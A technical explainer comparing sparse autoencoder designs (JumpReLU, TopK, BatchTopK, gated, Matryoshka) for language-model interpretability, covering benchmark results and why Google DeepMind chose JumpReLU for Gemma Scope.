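TopK, BatchTopK and gated SAEs also replace ReLU's cutoff at zero with a stricter rule for which latents fire. After training, BatchTopK and gated SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, so the comparison is mostly between ways of choosing thresholds rather than between architectures.

### Counting per token or per batch

Because a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token, it needs no sparsity penalty. But a latent that is never in the top $k$ gets no gradient, so TopK training normally adds an auxiliary loss called AuxK. This loss trains the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (usually up to 512) to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave.

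TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the token is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by keeping the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Suppose there are two tokens, four orthogonal latents and $k = 2$, with pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on token A, and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on token B. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on A, and 2 and 0.4 on B, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 on A, and only 2 on B.

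| Rule | Kept on A | Kept on B | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 0.4 | 9.35 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU, every θ = 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.51 |

TopK can drop an activation of 3 on token A while keeping one of 0.4 on token B. BatchTopK avoids this by letting the number of active latents vary between tokens. In one BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with few active latents were start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

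BatchTopK can't run this way after training, because whether a latent fires on one token would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation that survives in each of a number of batches and average these values:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\text{smallest activation kept}\big]$$

From then on, the SAE applies the JumpReLU function with this one threshold for every latent, so a finished BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with equal thresholds.

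Sharing a threshold does no harm to isolated latents, but latents with noisy encoders need higher thresholds than the rest. Training can still make a noisy BatchTopK latent harder to activate by lowering its bias, but this also shrinks its activations when it fires correctly.

### A gated SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a different loss

The gated SAE has one encoder path that decides whether a latent fires and another that estimates how strongly. For a single latent with encoder direction $w$, and leaving out the decoder bias that the published version subtracts from the input first, let $u = w\cdot x$. The activation is

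$$f = H(u + b_{gate})\;\text{ReLU}(\rho u + b_{mag}), \qquad \rho > 0$$

Both paths use the same direction $w$, and the second rescales it by $\rho$. This is what "tied weights" means here. Now let $z = \rho u + b_{mag}$ be the pre-activation of the magnitude path. Multiplying the gate's condition by $\rho$ and adding $b_{mag}$ to both sides gives

$$u + b_{gate} > 0 \iff \rho u + b_{mag} > b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate} \iff z > \theta$$

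with $\theta = b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$. The activation is then $H(z-\theta)\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, which is the JumpReLU function whenever $\theta$ is positive. If $\theta$ is zero or negative, the gate is open on every token where $z$ is positive, and the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent. With $\rho = 2$, $b_{gate} = -0.5$ and $b_{mag} = 0$, for example, the threshold is 1. An input with $u = 0.4$ gives $z = 0.8$ and the latent stays silent, while $u = 0.6$ gives an activation of 1.2.

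Any JumpReLU latent can also be converted to a gated one by setting $\rho = 1$, $b_{mag} = b_{enc}$ and $b_{gate} = b_{enc} - \theta$, so the two designs can represent the same functions. Giving the gate its own directions would break this equivalence, but when Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried it on a one-layer model in the gated SAE paper, performance got slightly worse.

The difference is in the training. A step function passes no gradient back, and the gated loss gets around this without a pseudo-derivative. With $\pi_i = u_i + b_{gate,i}$ for the gate's pre-activations, it is

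$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x - \hat x_{frozen}(\text{ReLU}(\pi))\rVert^2$$

The middle term is an L1 penalty on the gate alone. The last term penalizes error in reconstructing the input from the gate's values alone, using a copy of the decoder that this term does not update. Without this last term, the L1 penalty would close every gate.

For the isolated latent from earlier, with an exact encoder and a feature of strength $g$, the last two terms sum to $b_{gate}^2 + \lambda(g + b_{gate})$, apart from a remainder due to other latents. This sum is smallest at $b_{gate} = -\lambda/2$, so the gate opens at $g = \lambda/2$. The gate's value is $g - \lambda/2$, shrunk as in an L1-trained SAE, but the trained autoencoder instead takes the activation from the magnitude path, which has no penalty, and gets $g$.

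A gated SAE with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a JumpReLU SAE with $\lambda = 0.09$ would both give this latent a threshold of 0.3. On realistic data, the two losses can give different results. The step function blocks the gradient of the actual output's reconstruction error from reaching $b_{gate}$, so the gate is trained on a substitute task. The L1 penalty also still acts on $w$, which both paths share. These are plausible reasons for a gated SAE to reconstruct less well than a JumpReLU SAE with the same number of active latents.

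### The 2024 comparison

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs in the July 2024 paper that introduced the JumpReLU SAE. BatchTopK did not exist yet. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of layers 9, 20 and 31 of the Gemma 2 9B base model. They trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens and checked the training curves to confirm that all had converged. The TopK SAEs used the AuxK loss. The gated SAEs came in two versions, one trained with the original loss and one with Anthropic's length-weighted L1 penalty.

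At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs had a consistently lower delta LM loss than gated SAEs. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better. The TopK SAEs used a fast approximate method to find the largest values, but exact selection gave similar results in a side experiment, so there was no sign that the approximation had put TopK at a disadvantage.

Five people rated latents without knowing which SAE each came from. For every design, site and layer, the researchers picked the SAEs with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, giving 81 SAEs. Each rater judged one latent from each SAE, in random order, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly represented a single concept. The distribution of the 405 ratings was similar for all three designs.

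Each design received 135 ratings, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and this test could easily miss a difference of 10 points between two designs. The gated SAE paper had the same problem a few months earlier. Its raters judged 342 latents, half from gated SAEs and half from ReLU SAEs, and the gated ones scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2 (p = 0.06).

The automated study was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explained each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation, much as in the scoring method described earlier. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but this difference was far smaller than the variation among latents within each design. Latents from an untrained JumpReLU SAE scored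 much lower, but still clearly above zero.

Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanation, though without seeing the activations again. An explanation that fits only those texts would still score well, and testing more latents wouldn't fix this. The averages also pool SAEs with very different L0s. Both studies support the claim that JumpReLU latents are about as interpretable as the others, but neither could have established a small advantage.

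Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU SAEs "a mild improvement" over existing methods, taking fidelity, interpretability and training efficiency together. They noted that the results came from one model, although early experiments on the Pythia models had looked very similar, and that nobody knew how well such measurements predict usefulness in practice.

### What a training step costs

A JumpReLU training step takes one forward and one backward pass, like a ReLU step, and each latent's activation depends only on its own pre-activation. A gated step runs the decoder twice, which adds 50% to the computation according to the gated SAE paper. TopK has to find the largest values on every token and compute its auxiliary loss. BatchTopK has to find the largest values across the whole batch, which contains 537 million values with 4,096 tokens and 131,072 latents. If several devices share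 the batch, they must either exchange information or apply separate cutoffs.

The gated SAE paper reports that the extra 50% in compute adds far less than 50% to the total time of a real training run, because much of that time goes into producing activations or reading them from disk.

The number of training runs can affect total compute more than the overhead per step. Bussmann and colleagues consider the sweep over λ a major drawback of JumpReLU, and training even three times instead of once adds more compute than the per-step overhead of any of these designs. The squared L0 penalty or a controller for λ can avoid most of that extra compute, but either one adds another setting.

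### Later tests on language models

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual stream of two models, at L0s of 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and lower delta LM loss than JumpReLU at all three L0s. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three, but lower delta LM loss only at an L0 of 16. BatchTopK outperformed TopK on both models. These results most clearly support letting the number of active latents vary between tokens, which both BatchTopK and JumpReLU do.

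In the largest comparison, *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0s from 20 to 1,000. For the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, the order from highest to lowest fidelity was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. P-annealing is a ReLU variant whose penalty gradually changes from L1 towards L0. Between L0s of 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, except that P-annealing and ReLU still had lower fidelity than the rest.

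Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether higher fidelity meant better results across their benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on fidelity, but at the L0s people usually choose, they were best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics. In these SAEs, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first few thousand, and so on through larger nested groups. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts.

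One of the five was feature absorption, where a latent for "starts with S" fires on most such words but misses a few because more specific latents fire instead. Another was removing unwanted correlations, such as a classifier's use of gender to guess a profession, by switching off about 20 latents. The nested design led by 30–40% on both. P-annealing beat gated SAEs on absorption although it reconstructed worse, and ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were best at detecting a concept from a single latent.

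So a lead of a few percent in fidelity is a poor guide to performance on most practical tasks, and whether the latents are nested matters more than whether the cutoff is JumpReLU or BatchTopK. The two choices are independent, because the nested loss is a sum of losses over several prefixes of the latents, and each of those losses can include an L0 penalty.

### A test with known features

The synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allows a more direct comparison because its true features are known. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five random seeds at each L0. They treated each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matched best, and combined its precision and recall into an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

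At L0s of 20 and 25, JumpReLU and BatchTopK had almost identical F1 scores, and they were very close in reconstruction and in how well their directions matched the true ones. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a top score of about 0.88. Ordinary supervised classifiers reached 0.97 on the same data, so JumpReLU and BatchTopK were both much further from what the data allow than from each other.

This equality depended on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tuning, which raised JumpReLU's bandwidth and starting threshold a thousandfold. The benchmark may also favor a shared threshold, because its features all have similar average strengths. If features in a language model vary more than this, separate thresholds would help more.

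### Live latents in the SAEBench models

In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) remeasured many of the published SAEBench SAEs and reported how many latents were live, meaning that they fired at least once in about 4.1 million tokens. For layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the number of live latents differed greatly between JumpReLU, at an L0 of 19, and TopK, at an L0 of 20.

| Width | Live, JumpReLU | Live, TopK | Delta LM loss, JumpReLU | Delta LM loss, TopK |
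| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 62% (2,500) | 99.8% (4,100) | 0.579 | 0.521 |
| 16,384 | 41% (6,700) | 98.6% (16,200) | 0.450 | 0.353 |
| 65,536 | 22% (14,400) | 90% (59,200) | 0.378 | 0.276 |

At equal width, TopK is clearly better, and its lead grows from 10% to 27% as the SAEs get wider. But the widest JumpReLU SAE has fewer live latents than the TopK SAE a quarter as wide, and the two have similar losses. In a plot of delta LM loss against the number of live latents on a logarithmic scale, all three JumpReLU SAEs lie within about 3% of the line through the two smaller TopK SAEs. The fit is slightly looser at an L0 of about 40. On these numbers, JumpReLU performs about as well as TopK for a given number of live latents, and does worse at equal width because fewer of its latents are live.

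An experiment in the same paper is a reason not to treat this as proof. Yin and colleagues trained one of the smaller JumpReLU SAEs for another 20 million tokens with a loss that revives dead latents, while keeping its activation function nearly fixed. The share of live latents rose from 81% to 99.9%, but the squared error fell by less than 1%. A latent counts as live if it fires once, even if it hasn't learned anything useful. Twenty million tokens may also be too few for a revived latent to become useful.

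The dead latents don't seem inherent to the design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few in SAEs twice as wide, on Gemma 2 9B. Within SAEBench, a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 712 had 96% live latents, while one on Pythia-160M with an L0 of 314 had 26%.

JumpReLU and TopK results on Pythia-160M are also much closer at a higher L0. With 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 155 to 160, JumpReLU had a delta LM loss of 0.116 and TopK 0.125, even though TopK had a slightly lower squared error.

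Yin and colleagues replaced the fixed activation function with a trainable one, a ratio of two polynomials with 20 trainable parameters that all latents share. When they started from a ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M, further training with this function cut the squared error by 35%, and the function developed a smooth jump near zero. The same extra training with the function fixed at ReLU cut the error by only 2%. When they started from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs of the same width, at an L0 of about 160, the trainable function cut the error by 2% and 5%, respectively. Most of the improvement over ReLU evidently comes from the jump, and changing the function's shape further helps little once an SAE has one.

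### Why the results disagree

| Test | Model | Training | L0 | JumpReLU's fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion tokens | about 20–150 | level with TopK or better, ahead of gated |
| Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 1 billion tokens | 16–64 | behind BatchTopK |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 1 billion tokens | 16–64 | mixed against BatchTopK |
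| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 500 million tokens | below 100 | behind BatchTopK and TopK |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | synthetic | 200 million samples | 20–25 | level with BatchTopK |

On language models, JumpReLU did best in the longest runs and worst in shorter ones, as we would expect from how slowly its thresholds rise. We can apply the earlier estimate for empty windows to a latent whose feature occurs on 0.05% of tokens, assuming the original bandwidth, starting threshold and input scale. Its threshold would take about 2 billion tokens to rise in DeepMind's runs, roughly a quarter of the total. With the higher learning rate of the later tests, it would take about 530 million tokens in the runs of Bussmann and colleagues, or half the total, and 375 million in those of Karvonen and colleagues, or three-quarters of the total.

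These figures are rough and probably too pessimistic for the early part of the climb, but they show that a training budget ample for TopK can be tight for JumpReLU. Karvonen and colleagues checked their own budget by testing TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points during training, and most metrics had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens. However, the check did not cover JumpReLU SAEs, which also have to train their thresholds.

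Most of these comparisons trained JumpReLU with settings close to those DeepMind had chosen for much longer runs. Karvonen and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about four times DeepMind's, and raised λ to its full value within 10 million tokens instead of 41 million. Either change could make latents stop activating before they learn a useful direction, and the JumpReLU loss has no term like AuxK to revive them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the settings to the task, the gap between JumpReLU and BatchTopK closed. Chanin's difficulties with short runs on language models also suggest that the settings contributed to JumpReLU's weaker results.

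**Target L0.** In SAEBench, the ranking of architectures was clear only below an L0 of 100. At the same width on Pythia-160M, JumpReLU was 11% worse than TopK on delta LM loss at an L0 of about 20 and 7% better at about 155. As described earlier, learned thresholds seem to have an advantage over a single shared threshold at still higher L0s, which a benchmark that stops at an L0 of 64 would miss.

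Missing the target L0 also distorts comparisons. On Pythia-160M, an L0 of 19 instead of 20 makes an SAE's delta LM loss 3–4% worse, which is as large as some of the differences papers report between designs.

Squared error favours TopK and BatchTopK more than delta LM loss does. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK won on squared error at every L0 but on delta LM loss at only one, and the results for Pythia-160M at an L0 of about 155 split the same way. Nobody has explained this pattern, but papers that report only reconstruction error will tend to rank JumpReLU lower than papers that also measure delta LM loss.

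JumpReLU does best on the Gemma models and worst on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. DeepMind developed the method on Gemma, among other models, and its default settings may suit Gemma better. Model size could also matter, but the tests change too many things at once to separate the two explanations.

Random variation is also a problem in comparisons on language models, few of which repeat a run with different seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say several SAEBench metrics are too noisy to detect small differences between designs.

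None of these comparisons isolates the effect of letting thresholds differ between latents, which is the only difference between the JumpReLU and BatchTopK designs after training. A cleaner experiment would start from a trained BatchTopK SAE, copy its shared threshold to every latent, and then train only the thresholds with an L0 penalty at the same average L0. Any improvement would have to come from letting the thresholds differ.

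### When to choose which

**BatchTopK** is the safest choice for a first SAE on an unfamiliar model, for any training run below about a billion tokens, and for any L0 below 100. It reaches its target L0 without a sweep, has no bandwidth or starting threshold to tune, and doesn't need training time for thresholds to rise. The trained SAE can be published in JumpReLU form with a single shared threshold, so JumpReLU software can run it without changes. The average L0 then holds only for text like the training data and is worth measuring again on very different text.

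**JumpReLU** makes more sense for long runs, for an L0 above 100, and for large projects that train many SAEs on one family of models, where the tuning effort is spread over all of them. It is also the natural choice for a custom sparsity penalty, such as the one on firing frequency, because the pseudo-derivatives work with any loss that depends on which latents fire. A poor result can come from dead latents rather than the design, so it is worth checking how many latents are live. If half the latents never fire, the first thing to change is the learning rate, the warm-up of λ or the starting threshold.

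TopK is best when every token must have the same number of active latents, for example because a later program requires a fixed-size list or memory is limited. Otherwise, BatchTopK gives better reconstructions at the same average L0 and is hardly more complicated.

**Gated SAEs** are now hard to recommend for general use. They take more compute per training step than JumpReLU SAEs and reconstructed less well in both the 2024 comparison and SAEBench, although the two represent exactly the same functions. Their remaining advantage is that few of their latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, even without an extra penalty. Existing gated SAEs don't need retraining to work with newer tools. The formula for $\theta$ converts each latent whose threshold comes out positive, and setting the threshold to zero gives the same output for the others.

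If the SAE is meant to detect concepts or to change one without disturbing others, a nested loss is the first thing to try, with whichever cutoff is easier to train. The SAEBench results suggest comparing candidates on the task itself at several L0s between 20 and 200, because their ranking can reverse from one L0 to another.

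## Why Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope appeared in July 2024, the same month as the JumpReLU paper, and all seven people who wrote that paper also worked on Gemma Scope. They had compared JumpReLU with TopK and gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models that Gemma Scope would cover in full. They had also used a width and number of training tokens that many Gemma Scope SAEs would share. The comparison was therefore closely relevant to this decision, though it provided little evidence about language models in general.

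### The stated reasons

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it was "a slight Pareto improvement over other approaches", meaning it reconstructed a little better at a given L0, and because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, which TopK does not. In the public announcement, they add that JumpReLU makes it easier to balance detecting features against estimating their strength, which significantly reduces error compared with the original design.

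Better reconstruction fidelity was JumpReLU's only advantage over every alternative available at the time. Gated SAEs also let the number of active features vary, and both TopK and gated SAEs separate detecting a feature from estimating its strength. The gain in fidelity over TopK was small and didn't appear in every comparison, so convenience probably mattered a good deal in the choice.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had listed JumpReLU's practical advantages. It acts on each latent separately, so it doesn't have to sort the latents on each token, and its loss needs no auxiliary term. The researchers' default settings also worked "quite reliably" on other models, sites and layers once the inputs were scaled.

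JumpReLU probably saved only a modest amount of computation compared with TopK. For SAEs with more than 16,384 latents, Lieberum and colleagues mostly split the latents across chips. With JumpReLU, each chip can compute which of its own latents fire without data from the others. With TopK, the chips would have to compare their largest values on every token. But at $k = 50$ each chip would send at most 50 candidates per token, far fewer than the 3,584 entries in the partial reconstruction it already has to share for Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. Sorting adds more overhead than this exchange, though the team had a fast approximate method for it.

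### Training more than 400 SAEs without separate tuning

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. The team trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, which gives 204 sites. With two widths at each site, that is 408 SAEs. The rest of the main release consists of a few extra widths, SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 27B, and some SAEs for the chat version of the 9B model. Counting each sparsity level separately, the team published more than 2,000 SAEs.

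If each of the 204 places had needed its own bandwidth and learning rate, trying four bandwidths with three learning rates would have taken 2,448 runs, even at a single width and sparsity level. That is more than the number of SAEs in some versions of the full release. Short pilot runs would have used less compute, but their results would have been misleading because short runs favour large bandwidths. Even without this tuning, the project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

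Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by using one bandwidth and one learning rate for every run. They still had to vary λ, which is a drawback of JumpReLU when someone needs only one SAE, but this added little work because they wanted SAEs at several sparsity levels anyway.

The curves of fidelity against sparsity changed smoothly from layer to layer in both models, so the shared settings didn't fail badly anywhere. The team didn't publish separately tuned SAEs for comparison, so it's unknown how much separate tuning would have improved fidelity.

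TopK SAEs can also share a training recipe. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained them on every layer of seven models with the same auxiliary loss weight throughout, and almost all of them ended with a negligible number of dead latents. Being able to reuse a recipe made JumpReLU practical for a large suite, but it isn't a reason to prefer JumpReLU to TopK.

### What the suite showed

Delta LM loss was highest on the residual stream, as it was later in Gemma Scope 2, although FVU was similar for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because all information passes through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it. If an MLP output has 1% of the residual stream's mean squared length, an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 introduces a hundred times less squared error there than one with the same FVU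 on the residual stream. The difference is due to the SAE's location in the model, so it isn't evidence for or against JumpReLU.

Wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0. Google DeepMind trained SAEs with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 on one layer of each model, using the same values of λ, so that others could study what the extra latents learn. They warn that a wide SAE may use some of its latents for common combinations of features it could already represent, which would improve fidelity without adding new concepts.

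In the 9B series, where the SAEs had an L0 of about 50, most latents fired less often as the width increased, but a cluster of very frequent latents remained even when the SAE was 32 times wider. This is consistent with the earlier explanation that an L0 penalty controls only the average frequency.

Lieberum and colleagues found that using bfloat16 caused negligible loss at the three widths they tested, at all three sites and in both models, even when the language model was in bfloat16 too. Low precision could in principle cause trouble for an activation function with a jump, because a small rounding error can switch a latent on or off.

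This may be because, once a threshold has settled, switching off a latent at that threshold raises the squared error by λ on average. With $\lambda = 6\times10^{-4}$ and inputs of mean squared length 1, that increase is about 0.06% of the input's mean squared length. Rounding also switches some latents on, which lowers the error by a similar amount.

The results were less encouraging for single-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP layer. At the same L0, the JumpReLU transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP outputs did. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the opposite on GPT-2 Small earlier in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than it helps transcoders, or that one of the implementations has an error.

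These results show that the JumpReLU training method works at scale, but they don't compare it with alternatives, since the suite contains no TopK or gated SAEs. The evidence that it works better than another method comes from the earlier comparison on Gemma 2 9B.

### The team's change of priorities

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. A linear probe, which classifies a request from a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 latents fit it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new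 data. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Partly because of other groups' negative results, the team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability but were still useful for exploring data and debugging. It advised SAE researchers to spend much less effort on "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs", although JumpReLU's advantage on that trade-off had been the first reason for choosing it.

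Fidelity still mattered in these tests. Linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions also did worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had discarded useful information. Smith and colleagues didn't report the same test with TopK or gated SAEs, so their results are evidence about SAEs in general more than about JumpReLU.

### What Gemma Scope 2 kept and changed

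DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Its main SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, in both base and chat versions. The five sizes have 188 layers in total. Each layer has SAEs at three sites, with two widths and two sparsity levels at each site. That makes about 2,250 SAEs for the base models and the same number for the chat models, not counting transcoders and more detailed sweeps on selected layers. Shared settings were even more useful at this scale.

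| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| Bandwidth, learning rate, input scaling | one setting throughout | unchanged |
| Sparsity penalty | plain L0 | squared distance from a target L0, plus a frequency penalty |
| Reconstruction loss | squared error | squared error with a nested (Matryoshka) loss |
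| Chat models | a few SAEs, trained on ordinary text in chat format | every SAE finetuned on the model's own responses |
| Other tools | transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | transcoders for every layer, plus models that span several layers |

The change for chat models followed from the probing project. Smith and colleagues had found little difference between training SAEs from scratch on chat data and finetuning existing ones, and recommended finetuning because it was easier.

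McDougall and colleagues also finetuned a few SAEs on a combination of squared error and a measure of how much the reconstruction changes the language model's predictions. None of this required changing the activation function.

According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 should suit most people who want to find latents connected to a behaviour. For tracing circuits, it recommends transcoders and suggests that 16,000 latents may be enough, because the compute required rises quickly with width.

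McDougall and colleagues repeat the claim that JumpReLU is a slight improvement on other approaches, but the Gemma Scope 2 paper reports no new comparison. By then the claim was harder to defend in general, because two published comparisons had found that BatchTopK performed better at low L0 on at least some measures, although they used much shorter training runs.

Another reason given for choosing JumpReLU is that its loss can directly target how often a latent fires. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could reduce the number of latents that fire very often, and said it was hard to see how to do this with TopK. Smith and colleagues then showed that such a change worked on one layer, and Gemma Scope 2 applied a version of it throughout.

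JumpReLU's flexibility is now a better argument for it than its small lead in fidelity. The team wanted to control L0, limit firing frequencies and add a nested loss, and it could do all three while keeping the same encoder, thresholds and bandwidth. But this argument depends on the case for removing frequent latents, some of which seem to represent real features.

Familiarity probably mattered too, since the team already had working code and settings for JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They were more interested in tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour. Given those priorities, it made sense to keep a design that worked, but that choice is little evidence of whether JumpReLU would have won a new comparison.

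### Other groups' choices

In June 2026, researchers at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology described a suite of JumpReLU SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The suite covers three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8B model. They say they chose JumpReLU because the Gemma Scope paper described it as a slight improvement and because Gemma Scope had strong results in practice. They didn't train TopK or gated SAEs for comparison.

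The Qwen3 researchers rely on Lieberum and colleagues for the claim that JumpReLU is better than the alternatives, and Lieberum and colleagues rely on the comparison by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Researchers behind three suites now repeat the claim, but it still rests on one set of experiments with one model, so the Qwen3 suite isn't independent evidence for it. The Qwen3 researchers also used DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001. The right bandwidth depends on the scale of the inputs, but their account of the training doesn't mention scaling them.

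The suite is better evidence that others can use the recipe. The group trained on public text with 14 GPUs, at a learning rate about three times DeepMind's and a batch size five times as large, and most of the SAEs reconstructed their inputs reasonably well. The latents could also change the model's behaviour. Adding one chosen latent's direction raised the 4B model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in one dataset from 69% to 95%. But the control was far from precise, because refusals on the safe prompts also rose, from 3% to 52%.

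Some results differed from Gemma Scope's. In the Qwen3 suite, SAEs on attention outputs did the most damage to the model's predictions, whereas in Gemma Scope, SAEs on the residual stream did. Gemma Scope takes attention outputs before attention's final linear transformation and the Qwen3 suite takes them after it, which may explain part of the difference. Widening the Qwen3 attention SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents also made their results less stable. A suspected cause is that the wider SAEs split stable features into less consistent pieces. Too little training is another possibility, since the 1.7B model's SAEs trained for only about 240,000 steps, compared with nearly 2 million for Gemma Scope's SAEs of similar width.

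Other large suites, including Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B), use TopK. People often take whichever design is available for their model. For example, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses TopK SAEs for Llama and Qwen and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma. For Gemma 4, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents, lists SAEs that Decode Research released in May 2026 as "gemma-4-matryoshka". The name refers to the nested loss, not the activation function.

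Qwen3-1.7B now has both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but comparing the published ones wouldn't show which design is better. The TopK SAEs were trained on the base model and the JumpReLU SAEs on the chat model, and they also differ in width, L0 and training text. A useful replication would train both designs on the same Qwen3 activations, with the same width and number of tokens, and tune each one separately.
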